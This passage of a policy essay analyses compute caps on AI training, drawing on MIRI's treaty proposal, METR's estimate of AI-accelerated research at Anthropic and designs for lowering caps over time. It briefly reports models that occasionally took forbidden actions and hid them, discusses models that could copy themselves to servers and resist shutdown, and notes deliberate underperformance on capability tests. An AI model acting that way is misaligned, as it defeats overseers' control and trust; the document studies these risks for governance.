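Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports work at the University of Chicago that weighted innovations by their effect. Josephson's team added three common improvements that help at any scale to a scaled-down version of GPT-2, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. They estimated from published results that the Transformer gives a gain of 10x to 50x, but only in large models. Josephson estimates that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and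 he expects hardware restrictions to slow progress without stopping it.

Gundlach and colleagues agree that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. An invention that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so a researcher with little compute may discard it. OpenAI's Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, where many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

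These findings conflict less than they seem to. By Barnett's count, all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but its greatest benefits came later, in models that used thousands of times more. Under a very tight cap, researchers would not have seen those benefits. A cap near today's frontier lets them test new methods with far more compute than they used to find most of the old ones.

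The compute used to develop each innovation has grown about 2.5x a year. If this continues, the median per innovation will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level could then start to slow research. However, Barnett's totals add up all the experiments in a paper, so a cap on each run would start to affect research later.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The historical estimates describe research done almost entirely by people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this has changed. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

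Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders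 cannot fully check the reasoning.

A rough calculation shows why this acceleration matters for a cap. If training compute grows 4.6x a year and methods improve 3x, effective compute grows 13.8x. If capability rises evenly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of capability gains requires effective compute to grow 13.8 × 13.8, or about 190x, a year. With training compute still growing 4.6x, methods would have to improve about 41x a year, or about 9x if the pace rose only 1.4 times. Anthropic's actual growth in compute is not public, but compute does not explain the acceleration, so better methods and data must.

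Developers under a training cap would still have this help, because they could use their existing models to search for better methods and data within the limit. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could test improvements to training data by trial and error, which needs only small runs. A freeze in scale would thus slow the loosening of a cap while AI assistance sped it up, and none of the estimates above accounts for both effects.

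## Choosing the starting level

If a regulator sets the cap too high, a developer may legally train a model that causes a catastrophe, and if the regulator sets it too low, people lose useful models that would have been safe. To weigh these risks, the regulator would need to know how much compute a dangerous model takes to train. According to MIRI, nobody knows this for superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous ability.

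A cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. A government can raise a low cap later, with some benefits delayed, but it can't reliably get rid of a dangerous model that someone has already trained. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) concludes that the world should wait, since almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later. The exceptions are people who die in the meantime of diseases that better AI might have cured. This asymmetry is a reason for caution, but it doesn't determine where to set the cap, because the same argument would support lowering any cap further.

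### Why scaling laws do not settle it

AI companies use scaling laws to predict how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it. They train a few small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend the curve to larger models.

In the previous section's curve for the Transformer, the removable part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.093. If that held for the largest models, raising a cap from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP would reduce this part of the loss by 35%. But the regulator wants to know whether the larger model could run an AI laboratory or help someone build a biological weapon, and can't infer that from the reduction in loss.

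MIRI mentions some attempts to connect a model's loss to its abilities. One is based on how hard it would be to tell the model's text from a person's. Others relate loss or compute to benchmark scores. For these to work, the scores have to reflect real-world ability, which is notoriously hard to ensure.

Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality. A company can hold both constant during a few weeks of experiments, but a regulator setting a cap for several years can't. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt had stopped progress in both, but the regulator would have to choose the first cap before then.

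### MIRI's case for starting below the frontier

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is at most a quarter of the compute used to train each of two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect models below the cap to be safe with mid-2025 algorithms, but they also want a buffer in case algorithms improve. By their count, 50 to 100 existing models were already above the cap.

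MIRI calls its choice of thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty takes effect, and that 10^22 FLOP will be too little even if someone secretly develops better methods afterwards. The second figure is lower because inspectors would check every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and allow only techniques on an approved list. A developer could therefore hide a forbidden new method only in a run below 10^22 FLOP.

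Another reason for a low cap is that existing models may be close to dangerous abilities. By late 2025, when MIRI was writing, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had also announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI is particularly worried about automated research because a ban on AI research would be much harder to verify if many people had access to such a system.

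MIRI also expected the treaty to take effect one to two years later, and methods would improve in the meantime. If they improved 3x a year, the rate MIRI cites, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a 2025 run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10x a year, it would match a 2025 run of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Most of the best models of 2025 were trained with less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so two years of fast progress could eliminate the safety margin before the treaty began.

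Some arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which led the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand warheads each. Their proposed treaty is less demanding in one respect, because people could keep using existing models. But nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained, whereas the countries that signed the earlier treaties knew what warships and warheads could do.

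MIRI's uncertainty is a good reason to set a lower cap, but it doesn't determine how much lower. MIRI chose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25 mainly because of experience with existing models. Scher and colleagues say that the performance of the best current AI indicates how much compute appears safe, at least with the algorithms of mid-2025. MIRI uses present models as its reference point, as advocates of higher caps do, but leaves a larger margin.

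### The case for 10^25 to 10^27

The main argument for a cap near the frontier is that the world has experience with models of that size. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. But this experience goes out of date as methods improve.

In 2023, Aguirre wanted to stop AI development at about the level of that year's best models. He admitted that humanity might not lose control until the next generation of AI, or the one after that. But he expected the AI race to become harder to interrupt, and thought that models comparable to those of 2023 were "probably manageable" if governments had the will to manage them.

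He suggested that 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them. Training GPT-4 had taken about that much, and it matched typical people on many tests. He also noted that a human brain may perform up to 10^16 operations per second, or roughly 10^25 over 30 years. Newer models make a fixed boundary at 10^25 implausible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training took slightly less, is only a few months behind the best models of 2026 in reasoning and far ahead of GPT-4.

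Aguirre also argued that little would be lost under a cap. Specialised systems can be extremely useful with far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 100,000 times less than GPT-4. A developer could use half of the allowed compute for general training and the other half to make the model superhuman at a narrow set of tasks. He quoted the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

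He expected better algorithms and data to make models considerably more capable at the same compute. That has happened, which supports his claim that a cap would leave most of the benefits available. But it also weakens his case that models below a fixed cap would stay manageable, because the same improvements also make them more dangerous.

By 2025, Aguirre was proposing a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the level he had singled out two years earlier. *Keep the Future Human* gives no calculation for this figure. Most of his reasons, such as that compute is measurable, support having some hard limit but not a specific number. The largest known run at the time had used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so his cap would have allowed a run about twice as large.

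*Keep the Future Human* says in a footnote that a precautionary principle should guide where to stop. Once a system has been built at great expense, the company will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out doubling the largest training run even once.

A higher cap would probably be easier to get through a legislature. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) say compute thresholds have the advantage of building on existing rules, such as the EU AI Act. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, but don't derive it from an estimate of danger.

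In the comments on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post about its thresholds, one reader expected resistance to 10^24 because it is far below the figures in EU and California law, which the reader suspected were chosen for political feasibility, not safety. One of its authors replied that the post had focused largely on safety. The EU and California laws let companies go ahead with training, so their figures are not evidence that a ban at the same level would be safe.

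Inspectors would also find a higher cap easier to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but gives this little weight. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. Another commenter on MIRI's post wanted enforcement to be a central consideration. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, a single H100 could do it in about 27 hours. No cap could prevent that, so the commenter wanted a plan that doesn't depend on preventing it.

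### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how much the starting level matters. Suppose a regulator's best guess is that a dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods. Suppose also that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. The regulator then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true amount lies between 10^26.5 and 10^29.5 FLOP.

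The probability that a cap permits a dangerous model after t years is then:

P = Φ((log10(cap) + t × log10(r) − 28) / 1.5)

Here r is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from its centre. A cap of 10^25 is three powers of ten, or two standard deviations, below the best guess, so the probability is 2%. A cap of 10^27 is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the best guess, which gives a probability of 25%.

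| Cap | Probability at the start | After two years of 10x progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.4% | 9% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2% | 25% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9% | 50% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 25% | 75% |

If training becomes 10 times more efficient each year, then after two years a cap of 10^25 FLOP carries the same risk as a cap of 10^27 FLOP did at the start. In this example, a low starting level delays the risk but doesn't remove it.

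The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them:

| Assumption | 10^25 at the start | 10^25 after two years | 10^27 at the start | 10^27 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Best guess of 10^30 | 0.04% | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Best guess of 10^27 | 9% | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| Standard deviation of 3 powers of ten | 16% | 37% | 37% | 63% |
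| Progress of 3x a year | 2% | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| A run of 5 × 10^26 with today's methods is known to be safe | 0% | 7% | 7% | 69% |

A regulator whose best guess is 10^30 could reasonably accept a cap of 10^27 for a while. One who is much less certain should worry even about a cap of 10^25, because doubling the standard deviation raises the initial risk at that cap from 2% to 16%. Lower caps are still safer in that case, but they lose some of their advantage.

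The last row quantifies the argument from experience. If everyone agreed that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and today's methods was harmless, the regulator could rule out danger at every smaller amount, and the initial risk under a cap of 10^27 FLOP would fall from 25% to 7%. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but using 2025 methods, so the actual evidence is weaker than the calculation assumes.

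These are probabilities that the cap would permit a dangerous model. A developer would still have to train it, and it would have to cause a catastrophe. If the chance of both was 10%, then choosing 10^27 over 10^25 would add about 2.3 percentage points of catastrophic risk at the start. The higher cap would be worth it only if the extra models it allowed brought benefits greater than 2.3% of the harm from the catastrophe. Few benefits would be large enough if the catastrophe were human extinction, which is what MIRI fears.

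### Whether present models are a safe reference point

In late 2025, MIRI believed frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Evidence from 2026 makes that less certain.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic also reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting its own staff use it widely, in case it damaged internal systems.

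Anthropic nevertheless concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It found that the model might save even experts substantial time on known chemical and biological weapons, and relied on filters and access controls to limit that risk. It considered the model too weak at open-ended scientific reasoning to give much help with new kinds of weapons.

In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not reach its AI research threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. The model did so well on many of the most objective tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic had to rely more on noisy trends and staff impressions. METR has since found that the pace of improvement at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which is about what the threshold describes, so the April judgement is no longer a good guide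 to the current frontier.

Anthropic also reported that its models rarely took actions they clearly should not have, and even more rarely seemed to hide having done so. The company called it "alarming" that the world appeared to be heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

None of this shows that present models can escape human control, which is MIRI's main concern. But Mythos Preview has been safe partly because Anthropic restricted who could use it. A training cap set at its level would let any developer build an equivalent model and publish its parameters. Open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones, so this could happen quickly.

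A regulator would also struggle to turn "as capable as present models" into a compute limit. Anthropic's description of how it trained Mythos Preview gives no compute figure, and the compute used to train the other leading models of 2026 is also secret.

The cap could instead be based on an older model that has proved manageable and whose training compute is public. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. About 2.4 years later, a developer could match it with roughly 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP if training methods had become 3x as efficient each year, or 1.5 × 10^23 if they had become 10x as efficient. By this rough calculation, MIRI's cap of 10^24 looks much less extreme, because it would hold new models to about the level of a good model from 2024. A cap of 10^25 would already allow better ones.

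### When a training cap is no longer enough

A low cap can prevent new training runs but can't remove existing models, so Scher and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could cause catastrophic harm themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model could therefore qualify just by being very good at AI research.

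Once such a model exists, its owner can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Training normally creates many copies on different chips, and developers save versions along the way. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. Even if tamper-proof logs covered the whole run, someone might extract the parameters through signals that the hardware leaks. According to Barnett, the developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. Rival governments would therefore have reason to doubt even a truthful claim of deletion.

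A training cap can't stop people from running a model once it has been trained, which takes only a few chips. A model that can automate AI research is a particular problem because it could find better algorithms without a large training run, and developers could then use them to train more capable models below the cap. Restrictions aimed at human researchers would do little to prevent this.

If a developer creates a dangerous model, Barnett proposes monitoring how the developer runs AI and watching for attempts to copy the parameters. If the parameters became public, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using the model. For a model that can copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, he cites a RAND report that explores measures as extreme as shutting down the internet, but he doubts that even those would be sure to work.

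Barnett writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is capable enough to drive dangerous AI development by itself, and that governments may find out only after a model has reached that level. He therefore recommends acting early.

If today's models do not yet meet Barnett's definition, a cap below the frontier could still prevent developers from training the first one that does. If one already does, even MIRI's 10^24 cap would come too late to contain it. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, for example by letting chips run only approved ones, instead of exempting every model trained before the treaty. The cap would still make it harder for other developers to train such a model, or for anyone to train a stronger one.

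## Whether and how to tighten the cap

A government that bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP is trying to prevent certain models from being built. As methods improve, developers can build the same models with smaller runs that the ban doesn't cover. The argument for tightening is that these models are just as dangerous when trained with 10^26 FLOP. Barnett also concludes that the threshold has to come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

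### The rule for constant capability

To hold the permitted capability constant, the cap has to shrink as fast as methods improve:

cap after t years = starting cap / r^t

If algorithmic progress multiplies training efficiency by r each year and the cap falls by the same factor, the effective compute of the largest legal run stays the same. After t years, that run has r^t times less compute but uses it r^t times more efficiently.

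| Yearly progress | Cap halves every | Years from 10^27 to 10^26 | To 10^25 | To 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A cap that started at 10^27 and fell 10x a year would drop below the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 17 months. The 60x estimate is for developers catching up with existing models, so the first two rows are more plausible for a cap that starts above the frontier.

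A regulator has to guess r in advance, and the error from a wrong guess compounds. After t years, the cap is off by a factor of (true rate / assumed rate)^t. A schedule that assumes 3x a year would lower a cap of 10^27 to 3.7 × 10^25 after three years. If the true rate was 10x, holding capability constant would have required a cap of 10^24, so the cap would be 37 times too loose. If the regulator assumed 10x and the true rate was 3x, the cap would be 37 times too strict.

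### A fixed number or a set schedule

The simplest cap is a fixed number. Developers can plan around it, and nobody has to agree on r. Scher and colleagues cite an arms-control precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a 150-kiloton explosion is no more powerful now than it was in 1974, whereas 10^25 FLOP produces a better model every year. A fixed cap therefore makes sense only for a short agreement or one that also stops methods from improving.

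The second design is a schedule that lowers the cap automatically. Yudkowsky asks for this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, also want to lower the cap over time, starting from a suggested 10^24 FLOP. Neither proposal specifies how quickly the cap should fall.

A schedule's main advantage is that the cap tightens without another vote. Apart from the compounding error, its weakness is that progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A cap falling 3x a year would take almost two years to make up for a jump of that size, and methods would keep improving in the meantime.

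Heim and Koessler describe another kind of automatic rule, which sets the threshold at the compute used in the largest training run to date, or at a tenth of that. This could work for a reporting threshold, but it would be useless as a ban. The threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model, and if nobody did, it would stay the same however much methods improved.

### Revision after testing new models

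The third design measures progress instead of predicting it. Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body could require tests of any declared model trained within the limits. Its officials would run the tests in their own facilities or monitored ones, and the results would inform decisions about changing the thresholds.

Suppose the best model trained with 10^24 FLOP reaches certain scores when the treaty starts. Two years later, the testers find that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP reaches the same scores. Methods have become at least ten times as efficient, so the body lowers the cap to 10^23 FLOP.

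The drawback is that testing always lags behind progress. If testing a model and agreeing on the new cap take six months, the cap is out of date by a factor of 1.7 when progress is 3x a year, and 3.2 when it is 10x. The regulator can compensate by setting the cap that much lower to begin with, but not for a sudden jump, because the first model to benefit from the jump may already be dangerous when the testers receive it.

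The tests are also immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and finds that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. It quotes the UK's AI safety institute, which says its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. It also cites Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard questions about biology is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but one that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous.

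This matters less for setting a cap than for approving a single model, because the testers only need to know whether new models do better than old ones trained with the same compute, not whether either is safe. But the comparison still depends on which tests they choose.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would need strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit their models and security, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The exact threshold matters less under this approach, since a model above it is not automatically illegal. But audits of finished models may come too late.

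### Revision by committee

In the fourth design, people meet to decide whether to change the cap. Under Miotti's proposal in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the parties must meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP and a regulated tier that starts at 10^21. The draft notes that dangerous systems will take less compute over time, but it doesn't say what happens if the parties disagree about the thresholds. A planned international agency would later take over adjusting both. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, also has the signatories discuss changes at least once a year.

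With annual meetings, the cap would be too loose by a factor of r just before each meeting. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. If progress were 10x a year, a cap revised every two months would never be more than about 1.5 times too loose, provided the committee estimated progress correctly and agreed on each revision.

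Agreement is the harder part. Under MIRI's plan, a technical body can propose a new threshold, but the United States and China can each veto it. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's director-general can change the threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council, on which both countries sit, approves it. If tests showed that the cap was ten times too loose, the director-general could lower it that day, but an objection from either country would restore the old cap a month later.

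Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But the rule also makes a loose cap hard to tighten, and a fixed cap gets looser as methods improve. One remedy would be to lower the cap on a schedule unless every council member votes to hold it, so that a deadlock would tighten the cap instead of leaving it unchanged.

| Design | Who supports it | How it fails |
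|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Precedent in nuclear testing limits | Permits more capable models every year |
| Falling schedule | Yudkowsky; Hausenloy and colleagues | A wrong rate compounds, and jumps go unnoticed |
| Tests of new models | Scher and colleagues | Comes after the fact; depends on weak tests |
| Committee | Miotti; Scher and colleagues | Slow, and a single objection can block it |

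These designs can be combined, and MIRI's agreement already links a committee to tests.

### The European precedent

The European Commission's power to change the EU's compute threshold is a precedent for letting a regulator set the cap. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It would do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the law.

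President Biden's executive order, since revoked, gave a similar task to the Secretary of Commerce. Scholefield and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have given such a task to a state agency.

The EU case shows that legislators will delegate the number, but the threshold had not moved by July 2026, so it is less clear that anyone will change it. The Act also doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. According to Heim and Koessler, the Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at any given time, which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier advances. The Act also mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the Act's reference to more efficient hardware reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold but don't make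 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any more dangerous. If the drafters of a treaty want its cap to fall, the text should say so and name the measure of progress to use.

### Restricting research so that the cap need not fall

If methods stopped improving, r would be 1 and a fixed cap would hold. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as compute. Its agreement would cover four kinds of work:

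- better or much cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI
- training methods that spread a run over many small sites or evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

A research division of the technical body would classify each activity as either prohibited or controlled (allowed under monitoring). Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

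Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. The first is that steady progress in algorithms, at 3x a year, would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Governments might be unable to monitor those computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. The second is that sudden progress could undermine the cap with little warning. The third is that some approach other than today's deep learning might succeed with far less compute, and then no realistic cap would help. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

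In practice, the restrictions would depend heavily on the list of permitted techniques. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would check on site that the code used only techniques on the list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The list would cover model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data, but not prompting, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

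In monitored runs, freezing the list has much the same effect as lowering the cap. Suppose someone invents a method that halves the compute needed. If the technical body adds it to the list, the effect is the same as doubling the cap, but if the method stays off the list, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve no more than before. The body would therefore face the same pressure over the list as over the cap.

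A list of permitted techniques would still leave two gaps. Developers could apply those techniques to better data, which may account for more of recent progress than better training recipes do. Inspectors would see the data but would have to judge whether an improved dataset counts as a new method. Researchers could also look for new methods in runs too small to need approval, as the inventors of the Transformer could have done. This would break the research rules, but the inspectors who check training runs wouldn't see it.

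Restrictions would help even if they only partly succeeded. If they cut progress from 10x to 2x a year, a cap would have to fall 32-fold over five years to hold capability constant, instead of 100,000-fold.

### Objections to restricting research

The practical objection is that research is much harder to see than a data centre. MIRI responds that the number of people involved is small, estimating that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble forbidden ones. In the 1990s, an international centre helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers.

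These measures might work against large projects. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop an alternative approach to AI. Barnett notes that researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States may not let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing humans will reveal much less.

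Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this topic in a personal capacity, thinks a government that seriously wanted to stop such research within its borders could deter most of it, as governments already do with chemical and biological weapons research. He thinks it is much harder to prove to a rival that no secret programme exists. He writes that the surveillance needed to be highly confident of this would be "extremely scary in itself", more so than monitoring chips. He considers this a serious and possibly fatal problem for a pause of several decades, but a less serious one for a pause of a few years.

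The inspections could also spread the knowledge the restrictions are meant to contain. Carlsmith worries that if an international body reviews a company's methods, staff loyal to a rival state may leak them, giving any secret programme better algorithms. MIRI's agreement is exposed to this risk because its technical body would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China.

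The objection from freedom of research is about principle as well as practical drawbacks. MIRI's agreement would forbid people to do, teach, fund or publish prohibited research. There are precedents, not all of them reassuring. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Whether this is constitutional remains unresolved, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996, the United States also used its arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography.

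Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it as necessary and hope the restrictions can stay narrow. The restrictions would cover work that would "significantly" increase general capabilities. That standard is vague, and a researcher often can't tell beforehand whether an idea will meet it. A cautious university lawyer would therefore probably advise against a good deal of harmless work.

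Governments that leave research unrestricted must therefore lower the cap and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Restricting research would let them keep the cap steadier, but they would have to monitor people. MIRI would both restrict research and lower the cap, because it expects some progress to continue regardless of the law.

### Benign work becomes illegal

The most obvious drawback of tightening the cap is that it restricts more people. If the cap began at 10^27 and fell tenfold each year, after three years it would stand at 10^24 and forbid runs that many startups can afford. After five years it would stand at 10^22 and make many university projects illegal.

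Supporters can reply that holding capability constant takes nothing away from developers, because a laboratory that could legally build a certain model when the cap began can still build one as good with better methods and less compute. This is true only for developers who know those methods, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret. If the cap falls as fast as the best company's methods improve, a university that works from published research may be legally limited to weaker models each year.

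The same problem arises between fields, because progress in training language models is a poor guide to how much compute a weather model or a robot needs. Exceptions like those in MIRI's treaty reduce the problem, but inspectors would have to check them, since a developer could describe a general model as a medical one. A cap that applied only to general-purpose models would need fewer exceptions.

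### Noisy estimates

Critics can also say that r is too uncertain to write into law. Under a schedule based on Ho's best guess of 10x a year, the cap after three years would be 125 times too strict if the true rate were 2x (the low end of his range) and 125 times too loose if it were 50x (the high end).

But keeping the cap fixed also means assuming a value for r, namely 1, and all the central estimates are higher. The uncertainty is a reason to lower the cap by a cautious amount and correct it often, rather than leave it fixed. Whether to err low or high depends on the consequences of each error, and a cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high.

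### Gaming the tests

If good test results lead to a lower cap, every developer benefits from poor ones. Companies can make a model underperform on purpose or, as Heim and Koessler warn, choose which evaluations to run. A company could also keep an efficient method secret and submit a model made without it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that companies with money at stake would work to meet any condition for relaxing a cap, whether or not doing so served the condition's purpose, and that others might work to keep the restrictions in place after AI had become safe.

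If inspectors run the tests, as MIRI proposes, companies have fewer ways to understate their progress. Access to the training code helps more, because inspectors may spot an unusually efficient method there even if the test scores are poor. The technical body could also train its own models with the best methods it has seen, which would measure progress without relying on what companies choose to submit. That would require considerable expertise and make the body a target for theft.

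### The stored-up advance

A cap limits training runs, but chips and ideas can keep accumulating. If the cap then ends, developers can use them all at once. AI policy researchers call this an overhang. Carlsmith lists it among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would have had no chance to adapt to the built-up progress.

Tightening the cap makes the jump in effective compute larger when the cap ends. Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP lasts five years, training methods become three times as efficient each year, and a company has enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP when the cap ends. Methods are then 243 times as efficient, so the new run has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP. If the cap stayed fixed, the best legal model before the end had an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the jump is 100-fold. If the cap fell to hold capability constant, the best legal model still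 had an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, and the jump is 24,300-fold.

Both cases end with the same model. With the fixed cap, people have five years of gradual improvement to notice problems, but they also live with more dangerous models during that time. Anyone who thinks the first dangerous model could be fatal will prefer the larger jump at the end, provided somebody has solved the safety problem by then. Someone who expects society to learn mainly from experience with slightly better models will prefer the fixed cap.

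The calculation probably overstates the difference, because it assumes that methods improve just as fast under a tight cap. Researchers who can't run large models can't find out which ideas work at scale. Some critics of compute limits instead expect a cap to speed up progress in methods, because people who can't scale up will look for fundamentally more efficient ones, which might also work in large runs. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that their proposed consortium might learn to get the same capability from smaller models to make them safer, and that if the techniques leaked, others could apply them to the largest models. They would therefore vet research before sharing it. The critics can be right only if companies are neglecting such methods today, although a large saving in compute would already be worth billions to them.

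Governments can make the jump smaller by raising the cap in steps, with a pause for testing after each one. Finke also envisages gradual increases. He warns that a fixed end date would let developers prepare a surge if they were confident the agreement would lapse. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify when further development is safe. Carlsmith similarly favours a decision at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes. Limiting chip production would reduce the compute waiting to be used, and restricting research would reduce the stock of unused methods.

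None of this helps if someone breaks the cap. Carlsmith calculates that, at an improvement rate of about 3x a year, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a leader who had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Under a fixed cap, developers who comply keep improving too, so the rogue doesn't catch up just by waiting. A falling cap takes that lead away, so it depends more on catching violators.

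Countries may also leave openly. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This would give the other parties a little time to respond.

### Why reporting thresholds may rise while a ban falls

Advice on existing AI laws often points the other way. Heim and Koessler give several reasons why regulators may need to raise a threshold over time:

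- Experience may show that models just above it are harmless.
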